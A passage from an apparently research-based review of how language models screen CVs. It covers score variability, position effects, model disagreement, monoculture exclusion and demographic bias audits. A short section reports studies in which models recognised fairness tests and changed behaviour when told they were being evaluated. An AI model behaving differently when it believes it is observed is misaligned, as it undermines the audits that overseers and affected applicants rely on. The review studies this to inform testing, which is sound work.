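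The cut-offs in the last column run from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 corresponds to "shortlist" for MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra and to "reject" for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who kept a pass mark of 60 and switched models could change who gets through without changing the rubric. Each cut-off shows only how well a model's scores match its own yes-or-no verdicts, so none of the four is a correct pass mark. Even the best cut-off for DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only about 78% of its verdicts, with shortlisted and rejected CVs weighted equally.

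A more elaborate procedure can change the result more than a rerun does. Gao and Jiang also split the screening between two copies of the same model. One saw only the CV and spoke for the candidate, while the other saw only the advertisement and asked questions for the employer. This gave the model no new information about anyone. When they adjusted the pass mark so that both procedures passed the same number of CVs, GPT-5.5 consistently passed 43 CVs in a single call and 36 through the exchange, with 24 CVs in both groups.

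Overlap here is the number of CVs that passed both times divided by the number that passed at least once. For GPT-5.5, two single-call runs overlapped by 74% to 87%, but a single-call run and an exchange overlapped by only 35% to 43%. The procedures differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered the overlap. It also had no outcome data to show which procedure chose better people.

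Small changes to a rating scale may also affect the verdict. Turner reports in *New Report Reveals The Quiet Biases Built Into AI Models* that the software engineer James Padolsey found models judged the same sexist text much more harshly on a scale from A to E than on one from 1 to 5. Padolsey also found that traits listed last in a rubric tended to get lower scores. He mostly tested judgements of texts, but an interview rubric that always puts "communication" last could lower candidates' scores for it in the same way.

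### Changing the order or the surrounding text

A position effect is a change in the verdict that depends on where a person appears in a list or pair. When Roy and colleagues asked four models which of two CVs was better, all four chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these two models chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so this result doesn't strictly support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker candidate then had the better chance.

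Lists of four showed the same pattern. The strongest CV was most likely to be chosen when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top. Padolsey found that models comparing pairs of texts also favoured the second option, choosing it about 61% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), however, found an advantage for the person listed first. An employer therefore can't correct for the effect without measuring it on the model and prompt in use. If the software sorts applicants by surname or date of application, a position effect favours the same kind of applicant in every round.

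The verdict on a candidate can also depend on who else is on the list. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs, including a nursing job for which clinical decision-making and patient care counted equally. Candidate A had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and candidate B had the reverse. They then added candidate C, who had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care. C beats B on patient care but is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should hire C, and adding C gives no new information about A or B.

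Yet adding C made the models more likely to choose A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have also found it in human recruiters. After the researchers averaged over every order of the candidates, the effect appeared in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. It persisted when the prompt warned against it. An applicant could in principle exploit the effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

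Both models are now old. The nearest recent retest, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), used a different kind of system on a different task, sorting texts such as bank customers' questions into categories. Adding one category changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of items, or in 15% if the new category was a near-copy of an existing one. The new category took support away from whichever one it resembled, which is the reverse of the attraction effect. If hiring models now behave this way, a similar rival would hurt a candidate's chances, and the trick with the second CV would backfire.

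The layout and style of a CV can also change the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* tested this with CVs for 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations. The researchers rewrote each CV to be wordier, to replace bullet points with paragraphs, to read as if AI had polished it, or to look like badly extracted text. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

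The rewriting changed the verdict in 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. These figures overstate how often a better candidate fell behind a worse one, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and moving into or out of a tie counted as a change. The models were also small and dated, but the most accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, still changed its verdict in 29.6% of comparisons.

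The effect may be smaller with spoken-style answers. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested 216 AI-written interview answers, made up of standard, conversational and concise wordings of each underlying answer. A rule that withheld a verdict unless all equivalent wordings received the same one held back 11 more decisions. Alsayed, who works for a company in the field, had no real candidates to check the decisions against.

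Text unrelated to a person can shift a model's judgement of their conduct. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) inserted short stories on subjects such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell before asking models to judge what somebody else had done. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, such as being less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute some of those experiments.

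The researchers used 500 everyday actions, which the models could call good, acceptable or wrong, and 250 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Unpleasant stories made the three small models harsher. For Qwen3-4B, the probability of "it's wrong" rose on average by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story and by more than 15 compared with a neutral story. The comparison with a neutral story is stronger evidence, because any added text might change a model's verdict. The effects were smaller and less consistent on the forum posts, which were longer. For Gemma 3 4B, the share of verdicts that blamed everyone involved rose by about seven percentage points compared with no story and by four compared with a neutral one.

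GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, mostly showed no significant shift when it judged other people. The headline figure of over 30% comes from a different task, in which a small model chose its own course of action. The study involved no applicants, so it gives a reason to test hiring systems with irrelevant text in the prompt, such as the previous applicant's file or an unrelated email thread, more than it shows that such text changes who gets hired.

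### Equal averages can hide arbitrary scores

A surname should not affect how a CV is scored. In Roy and colleagues' test of Indian surnames, it made no difference on average, but in some cases it could decide whether a candidate met a model's cut-off. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same CV 55 for Pooja Nadar and 78 for Pooja Duraisamy. That model's cut-off is 73, so only Duraisamy gets through. On the senior legal CV, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55, which leaves Jha one point below that model's cut-off of 56.

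The two Poojas both scored 85 on the full CV, and the two Snehas both scored 88. The gaps appeared only after the researchers deleted qualifications, so the name seems to have mattered more when the evidence was weaker. However, the researchers do not report how many runs produced each of these hand-picked scores.

When a test compares the average scores of two groups of names, gaps in opposite directions cancel out, but extra points for someone else with a similar background don't help the applicant who lost points. To find this kind of error, an employer has to check how much the scores for the same CV vary, as well as the averages.

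A separate test used first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three of the models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra did. On one surgeon's CV, for example, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's.

### Switching to another model

The verdict on a candidate can depend on which model is used. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs. Models disagree partly because they weigh the same qualifications differently. Roy and colleagues estimate that deleting the evidence of database skills lowers the backend engineer's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, eight with MiniMax-M3 and four with each of the other two models. Deleting the evidence of automated testing, also a stated requirement, slightly raised the score DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave.

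Some models are also harsher markers than others. The best measurement of this comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models marked 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. On the same essays, the harshest model's average mark was 219 points lower than the most lenient model's. But all 12 agreed with human markers about the order of the essays to a similar degree, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that checked only the correlations would see no reason to prefer one model to another, yet the choice could decide which students pass.

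Trained human markers also differ in harshness, but much less than models do. On a set of English essays with two human marks each, harshness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the humans. An essay mark judges a piece of work, so the gap may be a different size for judgements of character or fit, but there is no obvious reason why models should agree better on those.

Marks can change even when a user stays with one supplier. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and the average mark changed every time, by up to 133 points. Two groups of equally good students could therefore get quite different marks if their school updated its software after marking the first group. One of the models became unavailable halfway through the study, so users could not keep using it.

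### One model, many employers

An employer might respond by choosing one consistent model and using it the same way for everyone. That would be fairer to its own applicants, but if many employers chose the same model, they could all reject the same people.

Suppose each of ten employers has a 50% chance of rejecting a certain applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). If they all use the same model, prompt and pass mark, and the model always gives the same applicant the same score, they are in effect making one decision, and the chance is one in two. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) developed the theory of this "algorithmic monoculture". The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out fields of identical crops. Researchers use the term "systemic exclusion" for cases in which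 every employer screens out the same applicant.

Employers that use different models fall between the two extremes, because the models learn from overlapping text and developers train them in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated employers that ranked the same applicants for the same job description. Exclusion was by far the highest when all the employers used one model. It was only slightly higher when they used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random.

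Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured how often ten models from ten developers rejected the same job candidates. Each model chose between two short career profiles 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate in fewer than half of the runs. By this definition, 17.3% of candidates were excluded, compared with about 0.2% if every choice were random and about half if the models agreed completely, since one candidate in every pair has to lose.

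The figure was only 5.6% for the base versions of the same models, before developers trained them to follow instructions. That training made the models agree more, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of the change to the models getting better at choosing the candidate who suits the job. Much of the exclusion may therefore be accurate, and an applicant whom nine models reject in favour of a better-qualified rival has no special complaint against monoculture. But qualifications can't explain why 20.1% of candidates over 40 met the definition, compared with 14.5% of those under 40, because the researchers had changed only the graduation date, the name or both. The study used mid-sized open models, and real screening would involve fuller CVs and more candidates.

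The evidence from real applicants concerns an older technology. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that scored how applicants played a set of online games. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics used 555 scoring models to screen about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the software advised against 41.8% of applications. If that rate applied equally to every position and the verdicts were independent, only about two in 10,000 people who applied for ten positions would have failed all ten, but 4% did. The researchers made their own comparison, allowing for differences between positions, and also found that significantly more people failed every application than chance would produce.

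However, when the researchers had the company rescore 939 applicants against 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant would have passed 52 of them. An applicant would have needed to apply to about 25 related positions to reduce the chance of being rejected for all of them to below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the verdicts had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues also looked at the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters and found that rejections there matched the pattern of independent decisions. They take this as a sign that the correlation comes from centralised algorithms. But the fictitious CVs in that experiment were meant to be equally attractive, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in how attractive they are to employers, and some would do badly even with ten unconnected recruiters. The pymetrics data show that the same people kept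 failing, but not how much of that the shared supplier caused.

There is also a theoretical objection to the whole worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes employers that hire in turn from a shared ranking. The first takes the top candidate, the second takes the best of those left, and so on. Someone the first employer turned down can still get the next job, because there is less competition for it. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the employers share a ranking, but sharing one changes which ten. If the shared ranking is biased against a group, that group's members may be heavily overrepresented among them.

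This argument works if employers hire the best person available, but not if they apply a fixed pass mark, as many screening tools do, and prefer to advertise again or leave the post empty when nobody reaches it. An applicant whom the model scores at 60 gains nothing from a smaller field if every employer requires 65. The argument is also only about the number of jobs filled, but an applicant ranked last this year will be ranked last again next year if the employers keep the model and the CV stays the same.

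Run-to-run variation can help an applicant when several employers use the same model and rubric. An applicant with a 10% chance on each independent run has a 65% chance of getting through at least one of ten employers, while a perfectly repeatable model that rejected the applicant once would do so all ten times. But randomness is a poor way to give people second chances, because it gives them equally to applicants whom every employer would be right to reject. Using different rubrics would be a better way, because one employer might want something the others don't.

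## Demographic bias in paired-profile tests

In Roy and colleagues' test of Indian surnames, a name could change an individual score by more than 20 points while group averages stayed level. To find out whether such changes disadvantage women or Black applicants on average, researchers usually run a paired-profile test, also called a correspondence audit. They submit two files that are identical except for one demographic cue, normally the name, and compare the verdicts. Field experiments on human employers used the same method, but a model can judge tens of thousands of pairs.

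### How the test works

Gao and colleagues built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, past employers, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The names came from the lists used in the field experiments. After the researchers dropped incomplete records, 24,024 pairs remained. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

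A pair can end in four ways: yes to both, no to both, yes only to the White-coded name, or yes only to the Black-coded name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes only to the White-coded name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-coded name in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs it gave both candidates the same answer. Those pairs raise or lower both groups' success rates equally, so the selection gap depends only on the discordant pairs, the ones with different verdicts:

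(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a lopsided split. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The 953 pairs that favoured the White-coded name are 255 above that, or nearly 14 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of this distance, which simplifies to the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

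(953 − 443)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Gao and colleagues subtract one from the difference before squaring it, a standard correction that barely changes the result here. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 only one time in 20, so chance does not plausibly explain a value of 186.

The simple version of the test treats all 24,024 pairs as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of whole advertisements and recalculated the gap, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. They also had to allow for testing 14 models, because 14 independent tests at the 5% level have about a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test stricter.

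### The direction changed after 2023

The table lists the results for all 14 models, roughly from oldest to newest. Brackets mark gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level before the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Said yes (race test) | Race gap (+ favours White names) | Discordant pairs (race test) | Gender gap (+ favours men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
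| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
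| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | 7.4% | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap. With the Bonferroni correction, the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were also not significant.

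For the gender test, the researchers gave every profile a man's name and a woman's name within each race, which produced 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, as the only model that favoured men. Ten of the other 12 models favoured women, though Gemma's gap of 0.18 points was not significant after the correction. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or sex.

The contrast between old and new models is weaker than it looks because only one model dates from 2023. That model's answers were also yes for 91% of candidates, a far higher share than for most of the others. Release date isn't the only factor. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B within a few months of each other, but the 8B model had the largest race gap of any later model and the 70B model had almost none. The results for GPT-oss-120b need particular caution because its answers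 were yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 7.4% of the race pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but its race gap was near zero because the differences went almost equally in both directions. Some of these differences may be run-to-run variation. Each model judged each profile only once, so the experiment can't separate that variation from the effect of a particular name.

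### Whether alignment training caused the change

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from alignment training, or post-training, the later stage of development in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid answers they consider harmful. On this account, early models reproduced the racial pattern in the text they had learned from, later training pushed them past neutrality, and better training has since moved some of them back toward it.

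Their experiment can't test this, because the 14 models also differ in size, design and source text. They point out that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as a shared cause would predict. But without GPT-3.5-turbo, the gaps in the table are practically uncorrelated across the other 12 models with both results.

Comparing the same model before and after alignment training gives better evidence. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports small demographic effects in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger ones in their instruction-trained versions, which favoured women and Black candidates. Bone and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, with models on average 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants after post-training, although individual models varied widely. In a related test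 outside hiring, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed OLMo 3 through three stages of post-training and measured how often it assumed a worker was a woman when the description didn't give the worker's sex. After the first stage, the odds were 2.3 times those of the original model, and after the third they were 3.1 times.

These comparisons support the first part of the conjecture, that post-training can shift verdicts in favour of women and Black candidates. They don't support the broader claim that developers overcorrected for discrimination against disadvantaged groups in general, because post-training also made models harsher on disabled candidates in one study and on older applicants in the other. Nobody has shown why GPT-5.4-mini's bias ended up close to zero.

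### Scoring CVs from 0 to 100

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each candidate's name, experience, education and skills rather than matching CVs in pairs, so in a sample that large the demographic groups had practically equal qualifications.

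Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. Black candidates overall scored only 0.07 points below White candidates, because the advantage for Black women masked most of the penalty for Black men. Reporting only one figure for race and one for sex would not have revealed that penalty.

Differences this small change the outcome only for people near the pass mark. If the employer accepted scores of 80 and above, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, describes an expanded version with four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five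 models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below White men.

This finding on sex contradicts the result for GPT-3.5-turbo in the table. The model favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The question format might explain the difference. So might the number of candidates in the prompt, because An and colleagues submitted several CVs together while Gao and colleagues showed one at a time. The CVs, the names or an update to the model between the two experiments could also have contributed. A difference between model generations can't explain it, because both teams tested GPT-3.5.

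### Choosing between two people

Preferences can be much more visible when a model has to choose. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other. Each model chose the better candidate, then chose again after Rozado swapped the names. A model that ignored names and chose consistently would pick the same CV both times, so it would choose the woman exactly half the time.

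In Rozado's test, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of CV comparisons between a woman and a man. They judged each pair twice, and chose the woman both times in about 14 more pairs per hundred than they chose the man both times. All 22 models favored women. The preference was stronger in occupations that employ more women, and it disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which label each CV received.

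When the models instead scored the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference. A slight preference has a large effect in a forced choice between similar CVs, because little else separates the candidates. The name would therefore change fewer outcomes in a pool of applicants with very different qualifications than in a final shortlist. Even in Rozado's pairs, order mattered more than the name, since the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* reports a more extreme case in GPT-4o-mini, which chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs but chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time.

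The preference for women doesn't extend to every decision. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado tested 20 models on 12 decisions that benefit the chosen person, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 that harm them, such as a layoff or an eviction. In the beneficial decisions, the models chose women 56.4% of the time when the file stated the person's sex and 54.1% when only the name indicated it. They showed no significant preference for either sex in two medical decisions, about an organ transplant and priority for treatment. In the harmful decisions, they chose women 48.7% of the time, close to even. If the models favoured women in general, they should have spared them from layoffs about as often as they promoted them. Ethnicity made very little difference in either type of decision, and a negligible one when names were the only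 cue.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the format of the question changes who benefits. Lukk took 75 handwritten appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education and attached names associated with four racial groups and both sexes, making 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

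In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 of a place below White claimants, and Black claimants no longer had an advantage. The same models therefore favoured Asian claimants when rating and disadvantaged them when ranking. Both effects are tiny. A 0.067-place difference equals losing one place in every 15 rankings.

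Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent groups, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the median model split the money equally in every such group that varied race. In disguised groups, the claimants' stories also differed, but were arranged so that no race had more deserving stories over the whole experiment. Equal splits fell to 2% for the median model, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

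Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. That may be right, but the dollar figures probably exaggerate the extent. They average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation alone would put them above zero, and that variation is greater when the stories differ.

Race and sex also mattered far less than the reason someone needed money. People whose trouble was not their fault received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it. People who blamed something like heavy drinking received $795 more if they said they were getting treatment.

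### A retest in hiring, lending and medical triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the format could also reverse the direction of bias in hiring or lending, which would be a simple explanation for many of the contradictions between earlier studies. The study used 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. It had 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and combined every profile with the 40 names from Lukk's benchmark. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four profiles at a time with ties allowed.

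The main test, which the researchers chose before collecting any data, was whether Black job applicants would do better in ratings than in rankings. They did not, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The researchers also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and women in each domain and format. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

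A null result can mean that there is no bias or that the test is too weak to detect it. To check whether the test was too weak, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The test estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The test can therefore reliably detect a moderate bias but not the very small ones in dispute.

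Vohra and Ravikiran then used equivalence tests. Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test checks whether any difference is smaller than a size chosen in advance as large enough to matter. Researchers can rule out a difference of that size only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it in both directions. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 of a place in a ranking.

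In hiring, Black-coded names had a rating advantage of 0.047 points, and the upper end of the interval was 0.084, just inside the limit. The first interval for hiring rankings was too wide to rule anything out. After adding 12,000 more ranked profiles, the researchers could exclude any penalty above 0.052 places. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, so this result is slightly weaker evidence than a fully planned test would provide.

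These bounds exclude an effect of Lukk's size in hiring rankings and in the ratings for all three domains. They don't exclude one in the lending or triage rankings, where the smallest effects the test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 of a place. They are also consistent with a slight rating advantage for Black-coded names. The estimates for hiring and lending were almost the same, and both intervals were above zero before the correction. If the advantage is real, it amounts to about one extra point for one application in 20.

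For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap across the five models was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, so it was indistinguishable from zero. In the study of 14 models, Qwen3.5-397B had a gap of 1.04 points. The results may differ because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the candidate is a close call. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 hiring profiles, while Gao and colleagues had profiles for about 6,000 advertisements and so probably many more close calls. Neither result shows what happens when the prompt contains more information. Some gaps appear only when it includes details about the company, and cues other than names can have their own effects.

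Being listed first raised a profile's ranking by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. The difference was not statistically significant, so the position effect was not clearly larger than the demographic one.

### When a model recognises the test

Four identical applications with names from four racial groups look like a test of bias, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When they offered a list of possible answers, the models identified every transparent group as a fairness test. But they also chose that answer for 74% of placebo groups, which had nothing demographic to test because all the names came from one race and sex, so the list itself was suggesting the answer. When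 the models answered in their own words, they called 89% of transparent groups a bias or fairness test, but only 2% of disguised groups and none of the single profiles.

The models tied the candidates in every transparent group, much as Lukk's models split the money equally. These ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied every group in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood and all the names suggested the same race and sex. If four applications are equally good and the instructions allow ties, a tie is the right answer however the model interprets the request.

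The models described the hobby groups as bias tests just as often, so even with this control the experiment can't separate recognition of a test from ordinary consistency. In either case, a test in which every candidate ties doesn't show how the model ranks people whose files differ, as they do in any real pool of applicants.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values influenced answers that should not have depended on them. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this influence in almost all the models. Without the note, most models gave little sign of suspecting a test. The experiment didn't involve demographic bias, but it is a good reason to avoid obviously artificial test files. The problem is probably smaller for tests that show one candidate at a time,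 since none of the models said, unprompted, that a single profile was a test.

### Why the studies disagree

The age and type of the model explain some of the disagreement. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a significant preference for White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and for female-associated names in only 11.1%. It tested embedding models, which turn a CV and an advertisement into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Employers may well use these models to search CV databases, but the models don't give verdicts as chat models do, and developers usually train them differently. The result is therefore compatible with later chat models favouring Black candidates. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that chat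 models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

Question format can reverse the direction of the measured bias, even within one study. Lukk describes an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among candidates, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay for one person at a time.

A name can suggest class, age and familiarity as well as race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), whose *AgentFairBench* was the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, found that models' impressions of social class followed the intended race of the names. If such a name lowers a score, the test can't show whether the model responded to race, class or both. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six small models choose between first names to complete a sentence.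 The models tended to prefer older and more popular names, as well as White ones. A study needs several names per group, because a reaction to a single name can be mistaken for a reaction to the group. Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and sex, and leaving out any one of them made almost no difference.

Matching can also fail unnoticed. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction for a smaller set of applications, Black-coded names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. A larger study with a less careful check could have reported the error as its main finding.

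Most of the files are also unrealistic. Language models wrote Rozado's CVs, and Gao and colleagues described each candidate in a short structured record. Real CVs are messier and contain other signs of race and sex that change what a name adds.

Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, explains some of the remaining conflict, because a small study can miss a gap that a larger study of the same model detects. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times its standard error. For a paired test, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, that gap is about 0.44 percentage points with 24,024 pairs and about 2.1 points with 1,000. The smaller study would have a good chance of finding GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap, but only about a 10%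 chance of finding a gap of half a point.

In medical tests, the evidence against bias can be stronger for one outcome than for another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had 17 models assess written cases of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex, or name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in rated pain were all equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly all of those on the 50 clinician-written cases were within a quarter of a point. A smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended opioids, so the results give a hospital much less reassurance about prescribing than about pain ratings.

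Studies can also report bias where there is only noise. Morla and colleagues caught this error in their own draft. They had compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores of six demographic groups with the difference between two runs on the same file. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers averages about 2.25 times the difference between two, because six draws are more likely to include an extreme value. After correcting for this, they found only small effects in hiring. Wherever an effect remained, White men's names scored lowest.

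### What one to three points mean across a million applications

Suppose one model screens a million job applicants from two equally qualified groups, 500,000 White and 500,000 Black. If the selection rates differ by one percentage point, 5,000 fewer people from the disadvantaged group get through than from the other. A gap of 2.12 points makes the difference 10,600, and a gap of 3.01 points makes it about 15,000. Any one applicant's chances change very little, and random variation between runs may matter more to someone near the cut-off.

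How serious a gap is also depends on how many people pass. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point gap made little difference to acceptance rates, but it rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones. The gap in the Boston and Chicago field experiment was about a point larger, but it affected applicants' chances far more because so few of them heard back.

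The selection gap also leaves out most of the people whose verdict differs between matched files. If the million applications were 500,000 matched pairs, GPT-5.4-mini's results in the race test imply that the two files would get different verdicts in about 37,000 pairs. Nearly as many of those pairs would favor one race as the other, so the selection gap would be about 700 people.

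## Bias that swapping names does not reveal

A test that swaps only names can't detect whether a model treats applicants differently because of their dialect, a hobby common in one community, or months away from work because of illness. It can also test the wrong step. If one model summarises the applications and another scores the summaries, swapping names in the summaries will miss anything the first model left out.

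Influences other than names are harder to judge, because an employer may have a good reason to mark down an unclear interview answer, even if doing so counts against one group more than another. Anyone who finds a difference between groups then needs a second test to find out what caused it.

### Dialect and interview style

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can react to dialect even when a text never mentions race. They gave models short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. The models matched the writers of the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, they also convicted those writers and sentenced them to death more often. Some of the text pairs had the same meaning, so content can't explain the difference. The newest model in the study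 was GPT-4, so the results describe older models, but the same test can be run on any current model.

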